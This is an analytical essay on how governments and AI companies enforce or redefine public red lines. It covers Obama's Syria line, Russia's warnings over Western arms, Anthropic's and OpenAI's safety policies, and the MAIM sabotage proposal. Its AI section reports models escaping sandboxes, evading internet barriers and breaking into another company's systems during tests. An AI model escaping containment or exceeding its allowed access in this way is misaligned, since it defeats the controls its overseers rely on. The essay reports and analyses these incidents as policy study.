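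Salami tactics sometimes fail. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had used them in Cuba for a long time without realising how much the United States would tolerate. He suggested that a government with an ambiguous commitment could benefit from a reputation for occasionally overreacting, because its rival would be less sure which small steps were safe. Altman's idea depends on both sides being reluctant to fire first. A review of his work by South Asian Voices argues that it does not explain conflicts between India and Pakistan, since neither country has shown much reluctance to do so.

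### Talking one's way out

A government that decides not to respond still has to explain why. Schelling writes that the United States had "some residual commitment" that it did not honour when East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961. American officials argued afterwards that the wall had not violated any essential Western right. Schelling thought this redefinition only partly persuaded people.

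He expected a government to lose something by offering such explanations, because a commitment it could cancel with a statement would not have deterred anyone. In his account, however, the government mainly loses the credibility of its other commitments abroad. Voters may judge the same explanation more kindly than a rival does.

### A rule for when a leader enforces

A simple rule shows how gradual crossing and redefinition delay enforcement. Let *a* be the audience cost of an open retreat, *p* the share of the public that thinks the rival has crossed the line, *h* the harm of tolerating the breach, and *w* the cost of enforcing. The leader enforces when

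a × p + h > w

Suppose that *a* is 6 and *w* is 10, in points of public approval. The rival advances a little every month. Starting from zero, the share of the public that thinks it has crossed the line rises by 0.1 a month, and the harm rises by 0.5. After nine months, tolerating the breach would lose the leader 5.4 points in audience costs and 4.5 in harm, or 9.9 in total, so he still does nothing. In month 10 the total reaches 11 and he enforces the line.

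Now suppose he redefines the line after months 6 and 12, and each time the public accepts the new version, so *p* falls back to zero. The harm keeps growing because the new wording does not slow the rival. He now enforces the line in month 16. If he had never declared a line, only the harm would count, and he would act in month 21.

| Month | Loss from tolerating the breach | With redefinition after months 6 and 12 | With no declared line |
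|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 9.9 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 11.0 (enforces) | 7.4 | 5.0 |
| 12 | | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| 15 | | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 16 | | 10.4 (enforces) | 8.0 |
| 20 | | | 10.0 |
| 21 | | | 10.5 (enforces) |

These numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities for a real red line, and the dates depend entirely on the values chosen. In this example, the declaration brings enforcement forward by 11 months, and two redefinitions then delay it by 6. A leader who redefined the line every month would enforce it in month 19, only two months earlier than one who had declared nothing.

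The public may also penalize a leader for redefining a line. In month 10, an open retreat would lose him 11 points and enforcement 10. Redefining the line would lose him the 5 points of harm plus the public's penalty for moving it, so it is his best choice only if that penalty is below 5. By month 16 the harm is 8, and he would redefine only if the penalty were below 2. Moving the line therefore becomes less attractive as the rival advances, even if the public never tires of it.

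If the public does grow tired of the leader redefining the line, the delay before he enforces it shrinks further. Suppose the first redefinition makes people angrier about any later retreat, raising *a* from 6 to 8. The leader then enforces the line in month 12, just before he would have moved it a second time.

If the leader counts only the harm of the latest step, *h* stays at 0.5. Even when the whole public thinks the rival has crossed the line, his total is only 6.5, so he never enforces it, which is the same result as with the settlers in the island example. Counting only the latest step is reasonable if the earlier ones are irreversible, but it is a mistake if acting now would prevent the next 20. And if the rival also makes retaliation harder with each step, so that *w* rises as fast as *h*, an audience cost of 6 is never enough to close a gap of 10.

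### Obama's line on chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012 a reporter asked Barack Obama whether he might use the military in Syria's civil war, if only to secure the country's chemical weapons. *Obama's Blurry Red Line* (Farley, 2013), a FactCheck.org article, quotes his reply that the United States would treat it as a red line if it saw "a whole bunch" of chemical weapons "moving around" or in use. Crossing the line would "change my calculus", he said, and bring "enormous consequences".

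This limit was vague about both the offence and the response. Obama did not specify how many chemical weapons made a "whole bunch", and changing his calculations did not commit him to military action. ABC News' *President Obama's 'Red Line'* (2013) points out that news organisations soon simplified the limit to a rule that Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, must not use chemical weapons on his own people. The public therefore remembered a more specific promise than the one Obama had made.

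Reports of small chemical attacks multiplied in the spring of 2013. On 25 April the administration told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed, "with varying degrees of confidence", that the regime had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. On a White House conference call that day, an unnamed official restated the red line as the use of chemical weapons or their transfer to terrorist groups. This version dropped the words "whole bunch", which made the limit stricter. It also dropped weapons "moving around", which loosened it, although Obama had called such movement a game-changer a month earlier, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Obama defends U.S. approach to Syrian conflict*.

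The official then added a condition about proof, saying the red line is "when we firmly establish" that somebody has used chemical weapons in Syria. The United States could not confirm how the victims had come into contact with sarin, because it did not know who had handled the samples before they were tested. Under the official's wording, a chemical attack by Assad would cross the line only once Washington was sure it had happened.

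The next day, in his *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With King Abdullah II of Jordan* (2013), Obama said that the world could not permit the "systematic use" of such weapons on civilians, but that this was "not an on-or-off switch", although a red line is supposed to work like one. RFE/RL reported that he said on 30 April that the government still did not know how, when or by whom the weapons had been used. A few days later, according to ABC News' *Obama Defends Syria Strategy, Says There Are No 'Easy Answers'* (2013), he told reporters that he did not make decisions based on "perceived" crossings.

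This redefinition may have been sincere. Both Obama and the unnamed official referred to the intelligence failures before the Iraq War, when the United States had invaded over weapons that did not exist. Carla Del Ponte, a member of a United Nations inquiry, said in May that she had strong suspicions that rebels had used sarin, though the inquiry said it had reached no conclusion. The administration's statements that spring could reflect either caution or evasion.

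Some people saw at the time that the delay might embolden Assad. Senator Dianne Feinstein, a Democrat, thought he had crossed the line and would learn that limited use brought no punishment. On the White House call, one reporter asked whether investigators could ever meet the standard of proof in a country at war. Another asked whether Assad, who had been raising the level of violence step by step, might feel free to escalate further. The official replied that the United States was watching very closely.

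On 13 June the administration accepted that the regime had crossed the line. American Forces Press Service's *White House Assesses Assad Used Sarin, Will Boost Opposition Aid* (2013) reports that the administration concluded the regime had used chemical weapons "on a small scale" several times over the previous year. American intelligence agencies estimated that these attacks had killed 100 to 150 people. The administration responded with more aid to the opposition, including military support that officials did not describe in detail.

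Obama had said in 2012 that his calculus would change, and officials could now say that it had. He had also promised "enormous consequences", and more aid hardly qualified. But the aid resembled the milder substitutes that reduced audience costs in Lin-Greenberg's experiment. Few Americans seem to have paid much attention.

### Ghouta and the retreat from air strikes

On 21 August 2013, a year and a day after Obama's remark, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a suburban area outside Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other estimates were much lower. United Nations inspectors confirmed the use of sarin but had no mandate to assign blame. In *Statement by National Security Advisor Susan E. Rice on the UN’s Report*, Rice (2013) said their findings added to the evidence that the regime was responsible.

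The attack left hardly any room for redefinition. It was large and killed civilians, and videos of the victims spread around the world within hours. In the rule's terms, *p* and *h* both jumped in one day after rising slowly for months.

The Obama administration prepared air strikes and expected Britain to join them. On 29 August the House of Commons voted by 285 to 272 against a government motion supporting military action in principle, and the prime minister, David Cameron, said he would respect the result. Losing its closest military partner made the strikes politically riskier for the United States. Two days later Obama announced that he had decided to use force but would first ask Congress to authorise it. He said the strikes would be "limited in duration and scope" (quoted in Providence, 2021).

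Those ten days are the closest the Syria case comes to lock-in. Obama had said publicly that he had decided to strike, and critics were questioning whether he would keep his word. Yet if backing down would have been too damaging, he would hardly have given the decision to a legislature that might refuse. He may have expected Congress to agree and share the responsibility, but asking for a vote also gave him a way to stop without changing his own mind.

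On 4 September, at a press conference in Stockholm, Obama said, "I didn't set a red line; the world set a red line." He meant the treaty banning chemical weapons and a 2003 American law on Syria. Farley objected that neither authorised American military action, and that Obama's 2012 remark had answered a question about military action. The redefinition was unusual because it changed who had drawn the line but not where it was. If the world and Congress had made the promise, they would share the blame for breaking it.

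A Senate committee approved the use of force that day by 10 votes to 7, but the full Congress looked likely to refuse. On 9 September John Kerry, the secretary of state, remarked that Assad could avoid an attack by giving up all his chemical weapons within a week. Russia took up the idea within hours. Obama asked Congress to postpone its vote, and on 14 September Russia and the United States agreed on a plan for Syria to disarm. By June 2014 Syria had shipped out about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals.

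Under the deal, Assad gave up weapons that he had refused even to discuss, apparently because he or his Russian allies thought American strikes were still possible. The threat therefore still had some coercive force after failing to deter the attack. Obama neither enforced the red line nor redefined it, and the deal spared him the open retreat that audience-cost theory is about. As a result, the case doesn't show how Americans would have treated him if Congress had said no and he had then done nothing.

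### American opinion before and after

Americans had been fairly willing to support military action while the question was hypothetical. In a Washington Post–ABC News poll of December 2012, 63 per cent said they would support American military involvement if Syria used chemical weapons on its people. In late April 2013 the Pew Research Center found that 45 per cent favoured military action if reports of such use were confirmed, while 31 per cent opposed it.

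Support fell after Ghouta. Pew found that 29 per cent favoured air strikes and 48 per cent opposed them in the days around Obama's turn to Congress. A week later, opposition had risen to 63 per cent. The questions were worded differently, which may explain part of the drop in support since December. But the experiments on broken threats suggest that support for keeping the president's word should have risen at least somewhat, and opposition to the strikes grew while Obama was arguing for them.

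In mid-September, 67 per cent told Pew they approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and pursue diplomacy, and 23 per cent disapproved. Only 26 per cent thought Syria would actually give up its weapons, so many Americans supported the delay while expecting little from it. Obama's overall approval in Gallup's polls stayed in the mid-40s from August to the end of September. More people disapproved than approved of his handling of Syria, but he was losing support over both the proposed strikes and the red line, and the polls do not separate the two.

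Obama's reputation may still have suffered among the politicians, journalists and foreign officials who kept bringing up the red line for years, but he did not accept that this should have swayed him. In 2016 he told the journalist Jeffrey Goldberg that proving a willingness to bomb was about the worst reason to use force. Providence reports that he later described his decision not to strike as his most courageous in foreign policy.

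From 2014 the Syrian government dropped barrels of chlorine, a common industrial chemical that it did not have to hand over under the deal, and the United States did not respond with force. In April 2017, after a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, Donald Trump enforced Obama's red line by firing 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase. Trump had not declared that limit himself, and in 2013 he had urged Obama not to attack Syria, so an audience cost for breaking his own promise cannot explain the strike.

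### Russia's warnings over Western arms

The last case in Maass's article is Russia, which took control of parts of Georgia in 2008 and of Crimea in 2014 without provoking an American military response. After Russia invaded the rest of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, it became the one trying to deter gradual moves. Western governments gave Ukraine more powerful weapons in stages, and Russia tried to stop each stage with a warning.

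On the first day of the invasion, Vladimir Putin warned other countries that they would face consequences greater than any in their history if they interfered. Russia's later warnings were more specific about which weapons it objected to, but seldom about how it would respond.

| Weapon or permission | Russian warning | Western step | What Russia did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable missiles and other early arms | 12 March 2022: a deputy foreign minister called arms convoys legitimate targets | Deliveries continued that month | Struck depots inside Ukraine |
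| Heavy artillery | April 2022: a diplomatic note spoke of unpredictable consequences | American howitzers arrived in late April 2022 | Struck railways inside Ukraine |
| HIMARS rocket launchers | 5 June 2022: Putin said Russia would hit new targets if Ukraine got longer-range missiles | Launchers with rockets of about 80 km range arrived in June 2022 | Said in July that its territorial aims had widened |
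| Patriot air defence | November 2022: former president Dmitry Medvedev called the systems a legitimate target | Promised in December 2022, delivered in April 2023 | Attacked a Patriot battery in Kyiv in May 2023 |
| Western tanks | 2 February 2023: Putin said Russia's answer would not be limited to armour | Promised in January 2023; German-made Leopard 2s arrived in March | Attacked them on the battlefield |
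| ATACMS missiles | 15 September 2022: the foreign ministry said longer-range American missiles would cross a red line and make the United States a party to the conflict | First used in October 2023; a longer-range version followed in spring 2024 | Putin called the delivery a mistake |
| F-16 fighters | May 2023: a deputy foreign minister warned of colossal risks | In Ukrainian service by August 2024 | Attacked airfields in Ukraine |
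| Western missiles fired deep into Russia | 12 September 2024: Putin said permission would put NATO countries at war with Russia | First ATACMS strike on 19 November 2024 | Widened its nuclear doctrine; fired a new missile at Dnipro |
| Tomahawk cruise missiles | October 2025: Putin spoke of a new stage of escalation | Trump declined to supply them that month | None needed |

The foreign ministry's warning about ATACMS most resembles a red line in the strict sense, since it named the weapon's main feature, used the phrase "red line" and said that crossing it would make the United States a party to the war. When Ukraine fired the missiles 13 months later, Putin said they would only prolong Ukraine's agony. He did not treat the United States as a party to the war in any new way. Russian officials had been saying since the spring of 2022 that NATO was already fighting Russia through Ukraine,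 so it was never clear what becoming a party would change.

Russia reacted most strongly in November 2024. On the day ATACMS missiles first struck Russian territory beyond the border with Ukraine's Kharkiv region, Putin approved a nuclear doctrine that treats a non-nuclear state's attack as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it. Two days later Russia fired a non-nuclear experimental ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. Putin called this a response to the Western missiles and claimed a right to strike the countries that had supplied them.

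He did not use that right. In September he had said that permission would mean war with NATO, but in November he only continued to attack Ukraine. The Oreshnik strike was milder than the response he had threatened, and the doctrine replaced the line that Ukraine's allies had crossed with one further on.

### Empty warnings or slow deliveries

Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, argued that the warnings were a bluff. In August 2024, after Ukrainian troops had entered Russia's Kursk region, he told his diplomats that the idea of Russian red lines was naive and illusory and had collapsed. The table supports him insofar as Western governments eventually sent nearly everything Russia had warned them against sending, and Russia did not attack a NATO country in response.

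Others stress how long the West took to cross Russia's limits. In July 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the administration was withholding ATACMS partly to avoid heading towards a third world war. That December the Wall Street Journal reported that the Pentagon had secretly altered Ukraine's HIMARS launchers so that they could not fire long-range missiles. Biden refused to send F-16s in January 2023 and agreed in May to let allies send them, but the first arrived more than a year later. Ukraine got permission to fire ATACMS deep into Russia 26 months after Russia's foreign ministry issued its warning about them.

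The delays had other causes besides fear of Russia. The Pentagon said it had few ATACMS to spare, and pilots take a long time to train. But limited stocks cannot explain why the United States forbade Ukraine to strike targets in Russia with missiles it already had. Russia's warnings, or the danger behind them, probably influenced at least that restriction. The delays gave Russia time to build fortifications and move aircraft and supplies out of range.

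The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a warning can fail to prevent a step and still delay it. The slow pace may also partly explain why Russia did so little, since each new weapon was only somewhat better than the last and no single delivery seemed worth a war with NATO. If so, Russia's restraint does not show that it would have accepted the same weapons all at once in March 2022. CIA director William Burns said in September 2024 that there had been a genuine risk of Russia using tactical nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2022, but he also said the West should not let Putin intimidate it.

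None of this is good evidence for audience costs. Western officials worried about Russia's nuclear weapons and how much Putin wanted to win, but they do not seem to have thought that the threat of punishment by Russians would force him to carry out his warnings. He also had little punishment to expect. The Levada Center, an independent Russian pollster, found that his approval stayed above 75 per cent from March 2022, although some Russians may have been afraid to answer honestly. Those who mocked the unenforced red lines were mostly nationalist bloggers. Russia arrested one of the best known, the former commander Igor Girkin, in July 2023 and later sentenced him to prison.

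Putin could keep both *a* and *p* in the rule small, because state television decided whether most viewers heard that anyone had crossed a line. The cost of enforcing, *w*, would have been a war with NATO. It is hard to find values for the other terms that would have made him act over a shipment of tanks.

One of Russia's limits did hold. On 5 March 2022 Putin said that he would treat any country imposing a no-fly zone over Ukraine as a participant in the war, and NATO never imposed one or sent its own forces to fight. This limit marked a difference in kind, which Schelling thought easier to defend than a point on a scale. But NATO had rejected a no-fly zone the day before Putin spoke, and Biden had ruled out sending troops in December 2021, before the invasion began.

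## What AI companies did when they reached their own limits

No government is yet on record as enforcing, or failing to enforce, a public limit on a rival country's AI. But AI developers have published limits on their own systems and have reached some of them. The two best-documented cases are Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

### How a company's limit differs from a threat

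A company that publishes a limit promises to restrain itself. It has no target to deter, and it enforces the limit by delaying its own products instead of attacking someone else. Its audience is also different. Employees can resign, customers can switch to a competitor, regulators can write stricter rules, and journalists can compare the old policy with the new one. The nearest equivalent of an audience cost is how much more the company loses by breaking its promise than it would have lost by never making it.

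Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, regards job applicants as part of this audience. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as writing that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice after a few recruits told them this was the reason. Thezvi suspects that some candidates mention such practices mainly to seem like a good fit.

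A company can also test its own model directly, but it then decides for itself whether it has reached its limit.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

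On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company dropped the pledge to pause and adopted more flexible responses. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies instead on published safety goals, regular risk reports and outside reviews of them. It also includes recommendations for the industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

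Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings over more than two years. According to Semafor, an executive gave *TIME* a second reason, saying that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The phrase refers to Ulysses, whose sailors bound him so that he could not follow the Sirens' song, and describes the deliberate loss of freedom that Schelling recommended to bargainers.

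A pledge like this can stop binding a company even if its audience cares as much as ever. Suppose that pausing would lose a company 4 points if its competitors paused too and 12 if they carried on, while breaking the pledge would lose it 9 in damaged trust. If the company expects a law to make everyone pause, it will keep the pledge. If it gives up hope of such a law, it will break the pledge, although the damage to trust is still 9. (This leaves out the danger of the model itself, which might be a good enough reason to pause without any pledge.)

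One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong forum discussion, had argued in an earlier post that responsible scaling policies would work mainly by turning into regulation, but he now thought this extremely unlikely. GovAI is less pessimistic and credits these policies with providing a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic's leaders evidently did not expect those laws to hold their competitors back enough.

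When Anthropic removed the limit, it had not announced that any model had triggered the pause, so it had not openly faced a choice between pausing and breaking its word. This was an extreme form of redefinition, because the company withdrew the central promise instead of reinterpreting it. Anthropic published the new text and its reasons for the change.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) continued to change, reaching version 3.4 on 8 July after five versions in under five months. The company posts marked-up copies showing the changes in many of the versions. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and for help with new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives safety goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. One of these, an automated system for finding ways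 around Anthropic's safeguards, met its target almost three months early.

*Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, November 2026), a short AI-written news item, cited a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had activated part of the policy shortly before its stock-market listing. Doing so could mean adding safeguards while development continues, so the report is not evidence of a pause.

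### What dropping the pledge cost Anthropic

Critics noticed the change at once. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* points out that the old policy had been a big part of Anthropic's pitch to businesses and consumers. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at a research group critical of the industry, said the company was dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. On the blog thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* accepts that Anthropic had reserved the right to change the policy but calls the decision a "gut punch".

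Others said the policy had never been much of a commitment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, said he would have felt betrayed if he had ever believed in it. A reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so beforehand. A critic in the other LessWrong discussion argued that the old policy had never made clear when Anthropic would pause, because that really depended on whether its leaders thought pausing was a good idea. If that critic is right, the pledge could not have produced lock-in, since the people it was supposed to bind also decided when it applied.

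The complaint persisted into October 2026, when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin included version 3.0 in a list of Anthropic's failings, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with a list of choices he thought had been costly, including delaying a model called Mythos. By then Anthropic had filed for its stock-market listing, so the broken pledge had not kept it from seeking public investors.

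There is no good measure of how many customers or employees the company lost because of the change, and the timing makes one hard to construct. CP24's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026) notes that Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon the same week, and Engadget reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was pressing it to give the military unrestrained access to Claude. Anthropic's stand in that dispute may have raised or lowered people's opinion of the company for reasons unrelated to the pledge.

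### How OpenAI reworded its Critical level

OpenAI sets out its limits in its Preparedness Framework. The highest level of danger is Critical, which a model can reach through skill at hacking, among other ways. A zero-day exploit is a way to attack software through a flaw its makers don't know about. The following table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

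| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First test for Critical | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels "across all software projects" without human help | Does so in "many hardened real-world critical systems" |
| Second test for Critical | Devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal | Same |
| Further development | Only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to High, the next level down | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |
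| A competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards | No special rule | OpenAI may adjust its own requirements |
| Mass persuasion | Tracked as a source of catastrophic risk | No longer tracked |

The new first test made the limit stricter, which shows that redefining a limit can tighten it as well as loosen it. A model that could break into many well-defended systems, but not into every piece of software, would have met the first test in 2025 but not in 2023.

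Other changes gave OpenAI more discretion. The halt lasts until the company has specified a Critical standard, which it writes itself. It can also lower its requirements in response to a competitor, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, it says publicly that it is doing so, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI drew a critical headline from Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, for dropping persuasion from the framework. OpenAI explained that it now tracked only risks of very large and sudden harm, such as thousands of deaths, and would deal with persuasion through other rules. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch judged the new version clearly better overall, but said it "isn't much of a commitment" because it was too vague about how certain OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

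### The pause of August 2026

During a test of their hacking ability in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Meanwhile, a separate, unreleased model called Astra was doing very well in OpenAI's own tests. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level.

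OpenAI acted on its limit before it was sure that Astra had crossed that limit, whereas the Obama administration had waited for firm proof in Syria's case. Acting without proof was easier for OpenAI because a mistaken pause would have lost it some time, while a mistaken air strike would have killed people.

OpenAI's response was also limited. On 7 August it paused only the Astra work that did not yet meet its new security controls. On 18 August it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while smaller ones continued.

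The company wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitored. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said staff could not proceed with their work until it met the new requirements.

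It is hard to say how much of this the published limit caused. OpenAI gave both Astra's abilities and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for slowing down, and later described the two-week pause as a response to the break-in. A company with no written threshold might also have stopped work after its agents attacked someone.

### Releasing a Critical model

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated Astra its first Critical model. Astra had escaped a web browser's security sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also taken full control of a well-defended operating system by combining several of its flaws.

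OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards were good enough to release Astra. In the company's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI planned to restrict Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might also interrupt customers' legitimate work.

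OpenAI therefore partly enforced its limit. It stopped some development, spent heavily on safeguards and restricted the release, and it announced all three measures. But it never halted all work on Astra, and it decided for itself when the safeguards were sufficient. In 2025 it had also said it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but on 18 August it was still promising a revision. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this as an admission that the framework was out of date.

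Further pauses followed. On 20 September a model in training got around the barriers meant to keep it off the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it was also holding back models such as GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The September halt followed an accident, and OpenAI had not announced that a model had reached a new capability level. Accidents may prompt a company to stop more reliably than thresholds do, perhaps because there is no dispute about whether they have happened.

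### Whether revising a limit is good practice

Both companies had said from early on that their limits would change. OpenAI called its 2023 thresholds speculative and its framework a living document, and Anthropic committed in its policy to updating it regularly. Both defend their revisions as the sensible result of experience, with some justification. In 2023 nobody had tested a model with Astra's abilities, and a company that stuck to its first guess might have stopped a harmless model or missed a dangerous one. Under its 2025 wording, OpenAI caught a danger that it might have missed under the first test of 2023.

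New evidence is a more convincing defence for dropping a pledge when it concerns the danger. Anthropic cited competition as part of its case for dropping its pledge, but a competitor's progress gives a company more to lose by pausing without making its own model any safer. Anthropic could answer that the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops while careless ones continue. That is a serious argument, but Anthropic could have made it in 2023, when it adopted the pledge. A company that accepts the argument should promise to pause only if others do.

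In the survey experiments, citing new information removed the penalty for backing down. Anthropic's critics were better informed than the survey respondents and less accepting, but they had followed the policy for years, which most customers probably had not done.

### What this suggests about governments

A company that pauses lets its competitors catch up, so competition gives it a reason to abandon its own limit. But competition gives a government a reason to enforce a limit on a rival country, because doing so holds the rival back. Anthropic's decision is therefore weak evidence that a president would abandon a red line on a foreign country's AI, though it is better evidence about whether a government would keep a promise to restrain its own AI programme.

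Enforcing a red line is also much easier for a company than for a government. OpenAI could pause some work for two weeks, restart it under stricter controls and keep the rest going, and nobody would retaliate. Its partial enforcement fits Schelling's advice to respond in small amounts, but it isn't evidence that a government would risk war.

The sample is also very small. Both companies chose to publish limits, so they probably care more about safety, or about appearing to care, than developers that published none. Their audiences could criticise them but could not vote them out, so the mild consequences for Anthropic do not show how voters would treat a president.

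The lesson about measurement applies better to governments. OpenAI owned Astra and could test it however it liked, yet it took more than three weeks to go from being unable to rule out that the model was Critical to concluding that it was. Its definition still left it to judge how many systems counted as "many" and which of them were "hardened". A government applying such a definition to a model in a rival country's laboratory would have far less evidence, and the rival would have strong reasons to dispute its conclusion.

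## Public limits on a rival's AI

Neither the United States nor China appears to have publicly declared a level of AI progress that the other must not pass. American export controls restrict the chips that China can buy, but they apply regardless of how advanced Chinese AI is, so they are not a red line.

The two governments have begun to talk instead. *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026) described candid exchanges during trade consultations in September 2026. Later that month, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on a regular dialogue about AI, which they decided to call "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said the dialogue would meet by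 November.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue to lead the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that the two presidents were due to take the dialogue further in Shenzhen the following week. None of this limits how far either country's AI may advance. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

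If a red line were set later, a government accused of crossing it could still use the incident channel to explain itself before the other side had to respond in public. The other side could also use the channel to make a threat privately, which would create no audience cost.

### What would trigger sabotage under MAIM

The best-known plan for threatening a rival's AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which an AI safety researcher and two technology executives proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They argue that no great power would let a rival gain sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental tasks. The rival might use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it. They therefore expect states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance.

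The trigger is a "destabilizing" AI project. The main example is an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. In one hypothetical case, an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person is copied 10,000 times. Even if this made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take one year.

Sabotage would start small and escalate. A state would first spy on its rival's developers, then secretly degrade their training runs or make their chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or power plants, first by hacking and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten things unrelated to AI.

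Hendrycks and colleagues write that each side's readiness to sabotage "must be common knowledge", so that each government knows about the threat and knows that the other knows. They want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other so that neither mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. Officials in the rival government therefore need to understand the threat, but voters need not hear about it.

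MAIM differs from a threat that relies on audience costs. Under the earlier rule, a leader enforces a limit when audience costs and the harm of tolerating a breach together outweigh the drawbacks of enforcing it. Under MAIM, the harm of tolerating a breach is supposed to be large enough by itself. A leader who believed that a rival was about to gain control of the world would sabotage its project with or without a public vow.

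A public vow to stop a rival's AI matters more if the harm would fall short of sudden dominance, and James Fearon thinks it probably would. His chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) broadly enough to include superintelligence. He argues that AGI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a nuclear rival's weapons in one strike, because thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right and nobody could test the plan beforehand. A perfect missile defence would not be enough either, since the rival could smuggle bombs in. Fearon concludes that the danger of sudden dominance is too small to justify preemptive attacks.

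If he is right, letting a rival pass a limit would do less harm than Hendrycks and colleagues fear, and attacking a nuclear-armed rival would remain extremely dangerous. A president would then need another reason to enforce the limit, and anger at a broken promise could be one. But leaders act on what they believe, and Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, points out in the same volume that fear of a disarming strike could motivate an attack even if such a strike were impossible.

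### Where critics say the line is missing

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out three conditions for a red line that can deter. The rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the line, others must be able to monitor it, and the threatening government must be able to communicate it clearly. MIRI thinks an intelligence recursion comes too late to be a good red line. By then the rival already has systems that can do AI research, and other governments might have little time to notice and respond.

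An earlier red line would cover a lot of ordinary work. A company that trains a model to write software also makes it better at AI research, whether or not it means to. Developers can't reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they often find ways to improve it after training. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

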